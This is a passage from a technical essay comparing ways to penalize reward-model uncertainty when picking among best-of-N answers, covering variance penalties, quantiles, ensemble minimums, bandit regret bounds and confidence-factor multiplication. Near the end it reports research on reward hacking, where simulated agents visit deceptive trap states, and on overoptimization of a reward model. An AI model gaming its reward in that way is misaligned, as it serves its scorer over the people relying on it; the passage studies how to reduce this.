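which is the benefit of a certain quality of m − (a/2)s². With a = 1, this gives 0.995 for A, 1.42 for B and 0.675 for C, so B wins. C wins for a below 0.21, and A for a above 3.4.

This argument supports a penalty on the variance s² rather than on the standard deviation s. If both penalties take 0.6 off B's score, the standard-deviation penalty takes 0.1 off A and 1.5 off C, while the variance penalty takes 0.02 off A and 3.75 off C. If all the quality numbers are multiplied by ten, λ can stay the same, but a must be divided by ten to give the same choices. No smooth benefit function yields the standard-deviation penalty, because the expected benefit lost to a small risk always shrinks with the square of s.

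The two penalties also differ when all candidates share an error. Suppose the evaluator's scores for this prompt are all too high or too low by the same unknown amount, which has a standard deviation of 2. This error doesn't affect which answer is best, and the variance penalty keeps the order the same because every variance rises by 4. But the standard deviations become 2.00, 2.09 and 2.50, so under m − λs, B now beats A until λ reaches 7.0 instead of 1.2. Preference data leave a constant like this undetermined for each prompt, so anyone using m − λs should remove shared errors before computing s.

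### A low quantile of quality

The standard-deviation penalty does follow from a different goal, maximizing the quality that the answer will exceed with a given probability. Under a normal posterior, a candidate's quality has a 5% chance of falling below m − 1.645s, so the candidate with the highest 5% quantile is the one with the highest lower confidence bound at λ = 1.645. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) states this equivalence for normal beliefs. Among the three candidates, A has the highest quantile up to the 11.5% level, B between 11.5% and 41%, and C above 41%.

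A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. An answer with a 96% chance of quality 2 and a 4% chance of quality −50 has a 5% quantile of 2, so it would beat A, B and C under the quantile rule. It would lose under the formula m − λs, because its standard deviation is about 10. So when quality isn't normally distributed, the formula and the quantile are different rules, and the argument for one doesn't justify the other.

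The best choice also depends on whether the aim is to protect one user or a total over many users. Over 1,000 prompts like this one with independent errors, always choosing C gives a total quality with a mean of 1,800 and a standard deviation of only 47. Its 5% quantile is 1,722, compared with 1,569 for B and 995 for A. A company that applied the 5% rule to each prompt would pick A every time and get a much lower total, even at the 5% quantile. If all the errors came from a single mistake in the reward model, they would not average out. The 5% quantile of the total would then be −668 for C and 836 for A, so the cautious choice, A, would be right for the company as well.

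Petrik and colleagues show that choosing by a lower confidence bound can be a mistake even for someone who worries about bad outcomes. They measure regret, the loss from not choosing the best candidate. Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean minimizes average regret, but they want to minimize the level that regret will stay below with, say, 90% probability. They prove that on some problems a lower confidence bound does much worse by this standard than the posterior mean.

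Their problems have one option of known quality and several better but uncertain ones. For example, suppose one answer is known to have quality 0, and nine others have independent qualities with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1. At λ = 1.645, each of the nine has an adjusted score of −0.045, so the rule picks the certain answer, even though one of the nine is almost surely much better. The certain answer has an average regret of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for any of the nine. With 90% probability, the certain answer's regret stays below about 3.9, while that of any of the nine stays below about 2.9.

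In simulations by Petrik and colleagues with up to 100 options, choosing the highest posterior mean also had lower regret than an existing pessimistic method. That method sets λ from the number of features d that describe the options, which gives 7.6 for d = 5 and 24 for d = 50 and makes the method easy to beat. But they also tried other values of λ and found none that did better than the posterior mean. Their own method did best overall. It limits regret by picking at random among several options with carefully chosen probabilities, which spreads the risk in a way that always picking the option with the highest adjusted score cannot.

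### The lowest score from several evaluators

The arguments so far assume one posterior. Someone with four reward models that disagree may doubt that any single probability distribution is the right one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) describes a rule for this situation, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions.

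They derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Most are standard, such as transitivity, but two concern uncertainty. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. Certainty-independence weakens von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Mixing two options with the same third option must preserve their order only when the third has a known, constant value.

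Suppose two reward models score answer Y at 1 and 3, answer Z at 3 and 1, and answer W at 1.5 each. Ranking answers by their lowest score puts W (1.5) above Y (1). But a coin flip between Y and Z has an expected score of 2 under both reward models, while a coin flip between W and Z has 2.25 under one and 1.25 under the other, so the same rule ranks the flip with Y above the flip with W. Full independence forbids this reversal, but certainty-independence allows it because the value of Z is uncertain. Someone who finds the reversal irrational has a reason to reject the rule.

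Taking the lowest score from an ensemble is an instance of this rule, where the set contains every member's beliefs and all weighted mixtures of them. A candidate's expected quality under a mixture is a weighted average of the members' scores, so it is never below the lowest score. This only makes sense if the members score on a common scale with a common zero.

With two members, the lowest score is the mean minus half the gap between them, which equals m − s if s is the standard deviation of the two scores. With more members the relation is only approximate. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding reward models therefore makes the rule more pessimistic, although more evaluators should normally reduce doubt. The axioms don't help in choosing the set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler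 show that a person's preferences determine the set, but not which set a person ought to have. Four reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds are a convenient set, but their lowest score doesn't correct for mistakes they all share.

### Rejecting an answer that cannot be worse

The formula m − λs can also rank an answer above one that could never turn out worse. Risk-averse and maxmin choosers never do this. Suppose one answer is certain to have quality 0, and another has a 10% chance of quality 1 and otherwise has quality 0. The second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so at λ = 1 its adjusted score is −0.2, and the first answer wins with a score of 0.

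An ensemble of ten produces this pattern if all ten members score the first answer 0, while nine score the second answer 0 and one scores it 1. The rule rejects the second answer even though no member scores it lower than the first. Taking the lowest score ties the two answers at 0, and taking the average favors the second.

Even a small λ can cause this failure. An answer with a chance p of quality 1 gets a negative adjusted score whenever λ exceeds √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.33 for p = 0.1 and 0.10 for p = 0.01, so any positive λ makes the score negative if p is small enough. The variance penalty has the same defect when the possible gain is large. With a = 1, an answer with a 10% chance of quality 5 scores 0.5 − 1.125 = −0.625. The exponential benefit function itself would still favour that answer. The two disagree because the variance formula follows from the function only when beliefs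 are normally distributed.

This matters most for answers that are simply right or wrong. At λ = 1, an answer with a 1% chance of being correct scores −0.09 and one with a 10% chance scores −0.2, so the worse answer ranks higher. This reversal holds for all probabilities below about 15%. On a hard problem where every candidate is below that threshold, the rule would pick the one least likely to be correct. Normal posteriors avoid the problem, since a wider normal distribution always has some chance of a worse outcome.

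### A limit on regret when every interval holds

Most of the theory behind lower confidence bounds comes from offline bandit problems, in which a chooser picks among options with unknown average rewards using only a fixed set of past observations. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates pessimism with two options whose true averages are 1 and 0. The first has N − 1 observations and the second has one, all with normal noise of variance 1. Choosing the option with the higher observed average is wrong about 16% of the time, however large N is, because the single observation of the second option can be high by luck.

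Subtracting a margin corrects this. With λ = 2 and a large N, the second option is chosen only if its single observation exceeds about 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. Shrinkage can work equally well. Under a prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, which matches these two options, the second option's posterior mean exceeds 1 only if its observation exceeds 3. The example is therefore an argument against using raw averages, but not against using posterior means.

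Unlike shrinkage, a margin comes with a guarantee that requires no prior. Suppose each candidate's true quality q lies within a margin b of its estimate m. Let c be the candidate with the highest m − b, and let t be the truly best one. Then:

- q_c ≥ m_c − b_c, because c's interval holds;
- m_c − b_c ≥ m_t − b_t, because c has the highest lower bound;
- m_t − b_t ≥ q_t − 2b_t, because t's interval holds.

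Together these give q_t − q_c ≤ 2b_t, so regret is at most twice the best candidate's margin. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof in a footnote and describes the result as folklore. Replacing t by any other candidate i in the second and third steps shows that regret is also at most (q_t − q_i) + 2b_i. Regret is therefore limited if one good candidate has a small margin, even if the best candidate's margin is large.

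The same steps give a limit of b_t + b_c for the neutral rule, which chooses the candidate c with the highest estimate, and 2b_c for the optimistic rule, which chooses the one with the highest upper bound, m + b. Suppose the best candidate has a margin of 0.2, and the neutral or optimistic rule chooses one with a margin of 3. The limit is then 3.2 for the neutral rule and 6 for the optimistic rule, compared with 0.4 for the pessimistic rule. If the two margins are swapped, the pessimistic limit is 6 and the optimistic limit is 0.4. The pessimistic rule therefore has the better guarantee when the best candidate has a small margin.

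In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) construct problems, for datasets of 500 or more observations, where choosing the option with the highest raw average loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though at least 91% of the observations are of the best option. Choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead gives an expected loss at most of the order √(log n / (pn)), where n is the number of observations and p is the best option's share of them. When p is at most one half, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

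When p is above one half, picking the option with the most observations does much better, with an error that falls exponentially in n. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single λ makes the lower confidence bound optimal in both cases. The rule picks the most observed option when λ is very large and the option with the highest average when λ = 0. In best-of-N, a very large λ selects the most familiar answer, whatever its score.

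### Pessimism, optimism and neither

Xiao and colleagues ask whether these guarantees favour pessimism over its alternatives. They study k options with average rewards between 0 and 1. Option i has nᵢ independent observations, with noise about as large as a standard normal. Each rule picks the option with the highest

observed average + α/√nᵢ.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when α is zero and optimistic when α is positive. The value of α can range from −β to β, where β = √(2 log(k/δ)) is large enough for all k intervals to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

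Every rule in this family is nearly optimal in terms of worst-case regret. Over all reward distributions, that regret is at most 12√(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the smallest number of observations for any option. No method can improve on this by more than roughly a factor of √log(kn). The proof of the upper bound hardly depends on the sign of α. Each estimate is off by at most one margin, and the adjustment moves it by at most one more, so the regret from comparing two options is at most four times the largest margin. The worst cases arise when the least observed option matters, and no adjustment can make up for the missing data.

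The rules perform very differently on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has many observations, while the optimistic rule does well if all the bad options have many observations, because it can then rule them out. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 options. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) derives a lower limit on the pessimistic rule's worst-case regret from the opposite case, in which the best option has the fewest observations and all the others have fixed rewards. That paper studies choosers who make further choices and see the results, a setting in which an optimistic rule achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

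Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best reasonable rule on every problem, even with two options and normal noise. They take two mirror-image problems, one where the first option is better and one where the second is. A rule that leans toward the first option makes very few mistakes on the first problem, and a rule that leans the other way does equally well on the second. Any single rule does worse than the better-suited of these two on at least one of the problems, by a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of n_min.

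Xiao and colleagues then find a criterion that does separate the rules by dividing regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when one knows which option it is. Under this weighting, the pessimistic rule's worst case is within a factor of about √log n of the ideal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do worse by an unlimited factor. The criterion closely follows the inequality q_t − q_c ≤ 2b_t and gives less weight to losses when the best option is hard to assess, which is where pessimism loses most. They accordingly call the result a characterization of pessimism, and someone who cares about those losses gets little reason from it to be pessimistic.

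In their more practical argument, a random subset of m of the k options has unlimited data and each of the others has one observation. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller upper limit on regret than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − 1/C(k, m), where C(k, m) is the number of possible subsets of size m. This lower bound rises with the number of options, from 50% for two options with m = 1 to 99.6% for ten options with m = 5.

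Upper limits on regret can mislead, so they also simulated actual regret. They spread the average rewards roughly evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, chose a random half or quarter of the options to receive 100 observations each, and generated up to 10,000 problems for each k. With only two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half the problems. As k grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both others quickly approached 100%. A random half of many options almost always includes a good one, and the pessimistic rule picks it, while the other two pick options that were lucky or unexplored.

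This result is compatible with Petrik and colleagues' finding that the neutral choice beats pessimism, because the two studies use different neutral rules. Xiao and colleagues' rule uses raw averages, and Petrik and colleagues' uses posterior means. In Xiao and colleagues' simulation, the true averages have a variance of about 0.023, so the shrinkage factor is about 0.7 for an option with 100 observations and 0.02 for an option with one. Shrinkage would pull nearly all the lucky single observations back close to 0.5 and leave the well-observed options in front, as pessimism does. The simulation therefore shows that a margin is a good substitute for shrinkage when no prior is available, but it doesn't support adding a margin after shrinkage.

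### Which bandit assumptions hold for best-of-N

Best-of-N resembles an offline bandit in that the evaluator's training data are already fixed when an output is chosen. N is also often large, which is where Xiao and colleagues found pessimism strongest. The other offline bandit assumptions fit best-of-N less well.

In the bandit problem, each option has its own observations, but a newly written answer has none, so there is no count nᵢ to put in the formula. Its score comes from a network trained on other answers, and its uncertainty depends on how that network generalizes. Results for bandits with contexts don't solve this problem. When S contexts each have their own best option, Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper bound on regret includes a term S/n. If every prompt in the data is different, S equals n and the bound is no better than the worst possible regret. A useful guarantee has to assume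 that prompts and answers share some structure. *From Curiosity to Caution*, for example, assumes that the answers' features are normally distributed and that quality is a linear function of them, and proves that a correctly set penalty then strictly improves on plain best-of-N.

Bandit noise also averages out with more data, but a reward model's bias toward long or polished answers does not. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 and the margin is only 0.3, the true value falls outside the interval, and the first step of the three-line proof no longer holds. And because best-of-N tends to select overrated answers, intervals that contain the true value for 95% of all answers may do so for a much smaller share of the top-scoring ones.

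Finally, the simulation assigned uncertainty to options independently of their quality. A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers similar to those in its training data. If those came from an older and weaker language model, the best new answers may be the least similar to them, which favours optimism. If dissimilar answers are mostly strange or broken, pessimism does better. A sample of answers with known quality would show which case applies to a given language model and evaluator.

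### Covering every candidate at once

The proof needs the intervals of the chosen candidate and of the best one, and nobody knows in advance which these will be. The usual solution is to make the intervals wide enough for all N to hold together. The chance that a normal variable lies more than λ standard deviations from its mean is at most exp(−λ²/2). The chance that any of N intervals fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, N·exp(−λ²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

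λ = √(2 log(N/δ)).

For δ = 0.05, λ is 3.0 with 4 candidates and 4.3 with 512. Using exact normal probabilities lowers these values to about 2.5 and 3.9. All four values are well above 1.2, the point at which A starts to rank first, although A is the safest of the three candidates but the worst on average.

Intuitively, the margin can grow slowly with N because the largest of N independent standard normal errors averages slightly less than √(2 log N). A margin that grows at this rate keeps pace with the largest overestimate expected among the candidates. It protects against the optimizer's curse without requiring a prior.

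If λ depends on N, adding irrelevant candidates can change which answer is chosen. Suppose one answer has an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With two other, poor candidates, N is 4 and the second answer scores higher after the margin is subtracted, 0.81 to 0.70. With 510 poor candidates, N is 512 and the first scores higher, 0.57 to 0.41. Anyone who wants a guarantee for the whole set has to accept this effect, but there is no reason for λ to depend on N if the goal is to maximize a fixed quantile of the chosen answer's quality.

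### A guarantee under varied human feedback

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, bring a guarantee of this type to best-of-N. They start from the observation that some annotators judge more reliably than others. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an annotator with characteristics z prefers answer y to answer y′ is

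σ(g(z) · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

A large g(z) means the annotator nearly always chooses the better answer. A value of 0 means they choose at random, and a negative value means they tend to choose the worse answer. The reward r is a weighted sum of features that a pretrained network computes from the prompt and answer, and g is a weighted sum of the annotator's characteristics. The method estimates the two sets of weights by alternately improving one while holding the other fixed.

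With enough comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights are approximately normal. Each answer's score then has a standard deviation s, which also accounts for uncertainty about the annotators' reliability. The pessimistic rule picks the answer with the highest r − λs. Liu and colleagues show that r − λs is the answer's lowest score over all weights in an ellipsoid around the estimate, so for a linear reward, subtracting the standard-deviation margin is also a maxmin rule.

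They state that the limit on average regret falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. When the reward is not linear, this requires sufficiently varied data and an initial estimate that is already close to the truth. The limit is small if the training data cover the kinds of answers that are best for each prompt, even if they cover bad answers poorly. This matches the bandit result that only the best candidate's margin matters.

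The exact form of the paper's limit on regret looks too favourable. Applying the three-line proof to each prompt and averaging gives a limit of twice the average margin of the best answers. The paper's theorem instead uses the margin of the best answers' average features, which can be much smaller because features that are positive for some prompts and negative for others cancel. If they cancelled completely, the limit would be zero even with finite data. The 1/√n rate still holds with the average margin.

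The size of λ is a more practical difficulty. For the ellipsoid to contain the true weights with 95% probability, λ must be about 2.8 with three features and about 46 with the 2,048 features in their experiment. An ordinary 95% interval for one answer uses 1.96. Covering only the N candidates for a single prompt requires a much smaller λ, about 4.0 for N = 128. Petrik and colleagues derive limits of both types for bandits, and the one based on the number of options is much tighter when there are many features.

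For the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained their reward model on 80% of 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, judged the chosen answers:

| N | Plain best-of-N | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
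| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The margin helped at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three variants of best-of-N that penalize short answers or answers unlike the model's usual output, and it raised the judge's score in 12 of 15 comparisons. They report no margins of error for these scores, and all the comparisons use the same prompts and the same judge, so the consistent gains are weaker evidence than they appear.

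The margin didn't prevent overoptimization. The judge's score fell by about 50 points from N = 40 to N = 128 with or without it. This may be because the uncertainty hardly varied between answers. Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval for the score difference between two answers on each of two prompts, one asking for a film review and the other for a cocktail recipe. Both intervals extend about 1.16 to either side of the estimated difference. If uncertainty varies as little among the candidates for a single prompt, the margin seldom changes which one wins.

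## Multiplying the score by a confidence factor

Subtracting a margin takes the same number of points off a score of 1 as off a score of 10. Some researchers instead multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows, which reduces the score by a percentage. Which output is chosen then depends on where zero lies on the scale. Preference training doesn't determine that, so multiplying makes sense only if something else gives zero a meaning.

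### The formulas

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, use an exponential factor. If r is the score and u its uncertainty, the adjusted score is

r · exp(−u/τ),

where a smaller τ means a harsher penalty. With τ = 1, an uncertainty of 0.6 removes 45% of the score, which is 0.72 points from a score of 1.6 and 4.5 points from a score of 10. If all scores are positive, taking logarithms preserves the order and gives log r − u/τ. The rule therefore subtracts a margin from the logarithm of the score, with penalty weight 1/τ.

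*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead divides the score by 1 + λu, which reduces very uncertain scores less than the exponential factor does. At u = 1.5, this keeps 40% of the score with λ = 1, while the exponential factor keeps 22% with τ = 1.

The factor can also be the probability that the answer is correct, or a stand-in for it. *ConfClip* (2025), a training method, multiplies the reward for correctness by the language model's confidence in its answer. This confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word pieces the model writes one at a time. If a 100-token answer has a confidence of 0.9, the model had only about a 0.003% chance of writing that exact answer, and neither number is the probability that the answer is correct.

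A related rule ranks candidates by m/s, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Investors call this the Sharpe ratio, where m is the average return above that of a risk-free asset.

### The winner depends on the zero point

Applying the factor exp(−s) to the three candidates gives a different winner after each of two shifts:

| Subtracted from every score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
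| 0 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.402 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.604 | 0.290 | B |
| 2 | −0.905 | −0.220 | −0.045 | C |

Every row has the same uncertainties and the same gaps between scores. In the last row all the scores are negative, and moving a negative number closer to zero raises it, so the rule rewards uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* proves that its score falls with uncertainty only when the mean is positive. But the problem starts before any score turns negative, since subtracting just 0.08 from every score changes the winner from A to B.

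Whenever candidates have different confidence factors, adding the same constant to every score can change which one wins. Suppose one candidate has a factor of 0.9 and another has a factor of 0.5. Adding a constant K to both scores adds 0.9K to the first candidate's adjusted score and 0.5K to the second's. A large enough K makes the first candidate win whatever the original scores were, and a sufficiently negative K makes the second one win.

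Preference training doesn't determine this additive constant. The constant doesn't affect plain best-of-N, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026), or selection by m − λs, but it can change which answer wins when the scores are multiplied by a confidence factor. Two reward models could fit the preference data equally well, with the same score gaps and uncertainties, and still lead to different answers being chosen.

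In the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the score has a fixed zero. The probability that y beats y′ is exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′)), so exp(r) acts as a positive "strength". Adding a constant to every score multiplies all the strengths by the same number, so a confidence factor can safely multiply them. But exp(r) · exp(−u/τ) equals exp(r − u/τ), so multiplying by this factor ranks the candidates exactly as subtracting a margin of u/τ from the score does.

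A general argument for pessimism also leads to subtraction. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of the reward with a worse one, but pays a price for moving away from it. The worst case is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β sets the price. A very high price gives the mean, a price near zero gives the lowest possible reward, and normal beliefs give the risk-averse chooser's variance penalty, with a = 1/β. Adding a constant to every possible reward adds the same constant to the result, so no β produces a confidence factor.

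### Cases where zero has a meaning

Some measures of quality have a natural zero, such as the minutes an answer saves its reader. Suppose the reader values every doubling of the time saved equally, so the benefit is log q, and suppose log q has a normal posterior with variance v. If the expected saving is m, the average benefit is log m − v/2, which is the benefit of a certain saving of

m · exp(−v/2).

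This is an exponential confidence factor, but it uses v, the variance of the score's logarithm, rather than the standard deviation of the score. An answer expected to save 60 minutes with v = 0.25 is worth as much as a guaranteed saving of 53 minutes. One expected to save 80 minutes with v = 1 is worth only 49. Measuring in hours would not change the order.

Multiplying by the probability of success is right when an answer either works or fails and a failure is worth nothing. Suppose one program has a 50% chance of working and is worth 10 if it does, while a simpler one has a 90% chance and is worth 6. Their expected values are 5.0 and 5.4, so the simpler program is the better choice. If a broken program is still worth 3 as a starting point, the values become 6.5 and 5.7, and the first program is better. In general, the score should be the value of failure plus the probability of success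 times the difference between the values of success and failure.

Multiplying a score by the probability that the answer is right makes sense only if the score measures the answer's value if it works. A reward model's score usually doesn't. Annotators tend to reject answers that look wrong, so the score already reflects some of the chance of failure, and multiplying by the probability would count that part twice.

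Shrinkage applies the confidence factor to a score's distance from the prompt's average, not to the score itself. In the earlier example, raw scores of 1.5 and 2.0 with factors of 0.8 and 0.5 became 1.2 and 1.0. Subtracting 3 from every score moves the average from 0 to −3. Shrinkage then gives −1.8 and −2.0, so the first answer still wins. Multiplying the shifted scores, −1.5 and −1.0, directly by the factors gives −1.2 and −0.5, so the second answer wins.

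*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* defends its formula by comparing it to a Wiener filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies a noisy signal by the fraction of its power that is signal rather than noise. Shrinkage uses the same factor, but the comparison supports shrinking scores toward zero only if the average score is zero. The paper's other derivation starts from the penalty that a risk-averse chooser would place on variance. It then replaces the variance with the standard deviation and drops the mean from the factor, so it no longer supports the formula that the experiments use.

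### The chance of reaching a target

Dividing by the standard deviation has a clear justification when an answer only has to be good enough. The economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors minimize the chance of a return below some disastrous level, a rule known as "safety first". For a normal posterior, the probability that quality exceeds a target t is

Φ((m − t)/s),

so the candidate with the highest ratio (m − t)/s has the best chance. The plain ratio m/s is the special case of a target of 0. For the three candidates, the chances are:

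| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| 1.6 | under 0.1% | 50% | 55% |

The rule picks A for targets below 0.88, B for targets between 0.88 and 1.47, and C for targets above that. Its dependence on the zero point is now useful, because the user sets the target. The rule also maximizes expected benefit if the benefit is 1 above the target and 0 below it.

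The target rule picks the same answer as m − λs when λ equals the winner's value of (m − t)/s. Every other candidate has (m − t)/s ≤ λ, so its m − λs is at most t, while the winner's is exactly t. For the three targets in the table, λ is 10, 1 and 0.13. The rule therefore penalizes uncertainty heavily when a candidate's mean is well above the target, and very little when the highest mean is only just above it. If the target is higher than every mean, λ is negative and uncertainty raises a candidate's score.

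People in finance have long disagreed about that last case. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010) notes that negative ratios can be counterintuitive, because the riskier of two investments with equal losses ranks higher. Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, changes the denominator, which in effect multiplies a negative excess return by the standard deviation instead of dividing by it. Akeda, in *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio*, rejects the idea that less risk is better when excess returns are negative and defends the ordinary ratio for both positive and negative values.

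Akeda is right for someone who has to reach a fixed target. With a target of 2, C has a 45% chance of reaching it, B has 25% and A has almost none, but Israelsen's correction would rank A first.

The ratio can give the wrong order when quality is far from normally distributed. Suppose one answer has quality 1 or 2 with equal probability, and another has quality 1 or 10 with equal probability. The second is at least as likely to reach any given level, but its ratio is 1.2, compared with 3 for the first. Pav (2015) corrects Roy's rule for the shape of the distribution in *Safety Third* and obtains a criterion that respects this kind of dominance. An evaluator that can draw samples from its posterior could instead count how many exceed the target.

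The target has to be in units of quality, since raw reward-model scores aren't comparable between prompts.

### Multiplication in preference training

Houliston and colleagues' reason for multiplying comes from training. They worked on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer an implicit score, r̂, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under a fixed reference model. Training pushes the preferred answer's r̂ above the rejected one's.

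DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, and some of those pairs have wrong labels. Houliston and colleagues wanted smaller updates on doubtful pairs. Subtracting uncertainty from the reward adds the difference between the two answers' uncertainties to the DPO formula. If both answers are equally doubtful, the difference is zero and the penalty disappears. Multiplying the reward by exp(−u/τ) avoids this cancellation and leads to the loss

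−log σ(exp(u₁/τ) · r̂₁ − exp(u₂/τ) · r̂₂),

where 1 marks the preferred answer and 2 the rejected one. The sign in the exponent flips because the derivation solves for the original reward, before the discount.

In ordinary DPO, the free constant is a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two answers. It no longer cancels once the scores are multiplied by a confidence factor, and Houliston and colleagues drop it from the derivation, arguing that it is usually close to zero. Dropping it amounts to choosing a zero point for each prompt's scores.

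They tested the method on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, using about 161,000 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Five small reward models, each trained on a different 90% of the pairs, supplied the uncertainties. The same five then scored the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts. The percentages in the table give the strength of the penalty relative to the average implicit score:

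| Training method | Mean score, all 500 prompts | Mean score, 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Subtraction, 10% | −0.005 | −0.300 |
| Subtraction, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Subtraction, 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
| Multiplication, 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| Multiplication, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Multiplication, 50% | 0.097 | −0.222 |

The standard errors are about 0.01. Multiplication did better than subtraction at every strength on the full set. On the most uncertain prompts, the two methods did almost equally well at their best settings, and subtraction did better at 50%.

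The scores themselves are weak evidence of quality, because the reward models agreed with the human label on only 67% of test pairs. For a prompt about which herbs could cure cancer, the human-preferred answer advised against herbs and scored 0.65. A model trained with subtraction scored 3.1 for a rambling list of remedies that included "essential oils that can cause cancer". The uncertainties for the two answers were almost the same, 0.25 and 0.27, so no penalty based on them would have reversed their ranking.

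Larger updates may also explain part of the gain. If training starts from the reference model, all the implicit scores are zero at first, and the factor exp(u/τ) increases updates on doubtful pairs by about 30% at the middle setting. It dampens them only later, as the scores move apart. Houliston and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO's learning rate, but only in steps of a factor of ten.

### Why this does not settle the choice in best-of-N

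Even if multiplying by a confidence factor clearly improved training, that would be weak evidence that it improves selection. In DPO, an implicit score of zero means that the model is as likely to write the answer as the reference model is, so shrinking the score toward zero means changing the model less. A reward model's zero has no such meaning. The cancellation that Houliston and colleagues wanted to avoid is also harmless in best-of-N, because equally uncertain candidates should keep their order.

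The experiments in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* are even further from best-of-N. They train simulated agents, some of which move around a grid with a goal worth 10 and deceptive traps worth 4. On the largest grid, the paper's method led to 274 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard method. But the uncertainty signal included disagreement among three simulated annotators, one of whom gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, which helped the method detect them. The paper's objections to subtraction, that it cuts off abruptly and that learning can stall at zero reward, matter for training but not for picking the highest of N numbers.

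No published experiment appears to compare multiplying with subtracting in best-of-N using the same candidates, scores and uncertainties. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes uncertainty in best-of-N by subtracting it. A fair comparison would have to tune both penalties and repeat the test after adding a constant to every score, because the constant could change the result for multiplication.

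## Scores turned into quantiles and win probabilities

Multiplying a score by a confidence factor only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero, which raw reward-model scores lack. One alternative is to use the probability that an answer beats a reference answer to the same prompt, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever scale the reward model uses. Converting each candidate's single score to this probability never changes which candidate ranks first. Averaging the probability over the possible values of each answer's quality can change the top candidate, and that average is the right quantity to maximize if the goal is to beat the reference.

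### Two meanings of "calibrated reward"

Researchers use the term "calibrated reward" for two different quantities. One is the within-prompt quantile, the share of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower than the answer in question, with ties counting half. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *InfAlign*, as do Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a model has only three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, their quantiles are 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95.

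A score is calibrated in the other sense if it matches the observed success rate, so that 70% of answers that score 0.7 are correct. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) seek this kind of calibration in process reward models, which score a solution step by step.

A score can rarely be calibrated both as a quantile and as a probability of success. The quantiles of the reference model's own answers always average 0.5, while their success probabilities average to the model's success rate on that prompt. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, even an answer at the 95th percentile is probably wrong.

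For each of ten prompts, Balashankar and colleagues plotted a reward model's scores for 100 answers against the answers' ranks. The points strayed far from a straight line on most prompts, so the researchers called the reward model miscalibrated. The plots show how the scores were spaced, but not whether the reward model put the answers in the right order.

### When the conversion changes the choice

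Balashankar and colleagues prove that, within a prompt, an output with a higher score never has a lower quantile. Converting scores to success frequencies with an increasing function also preserves their order, so neither conversion can improve the choice when each output has a single score. Park and colleagues accordingly say that calibration "is not required" for ranking in best-of-N.

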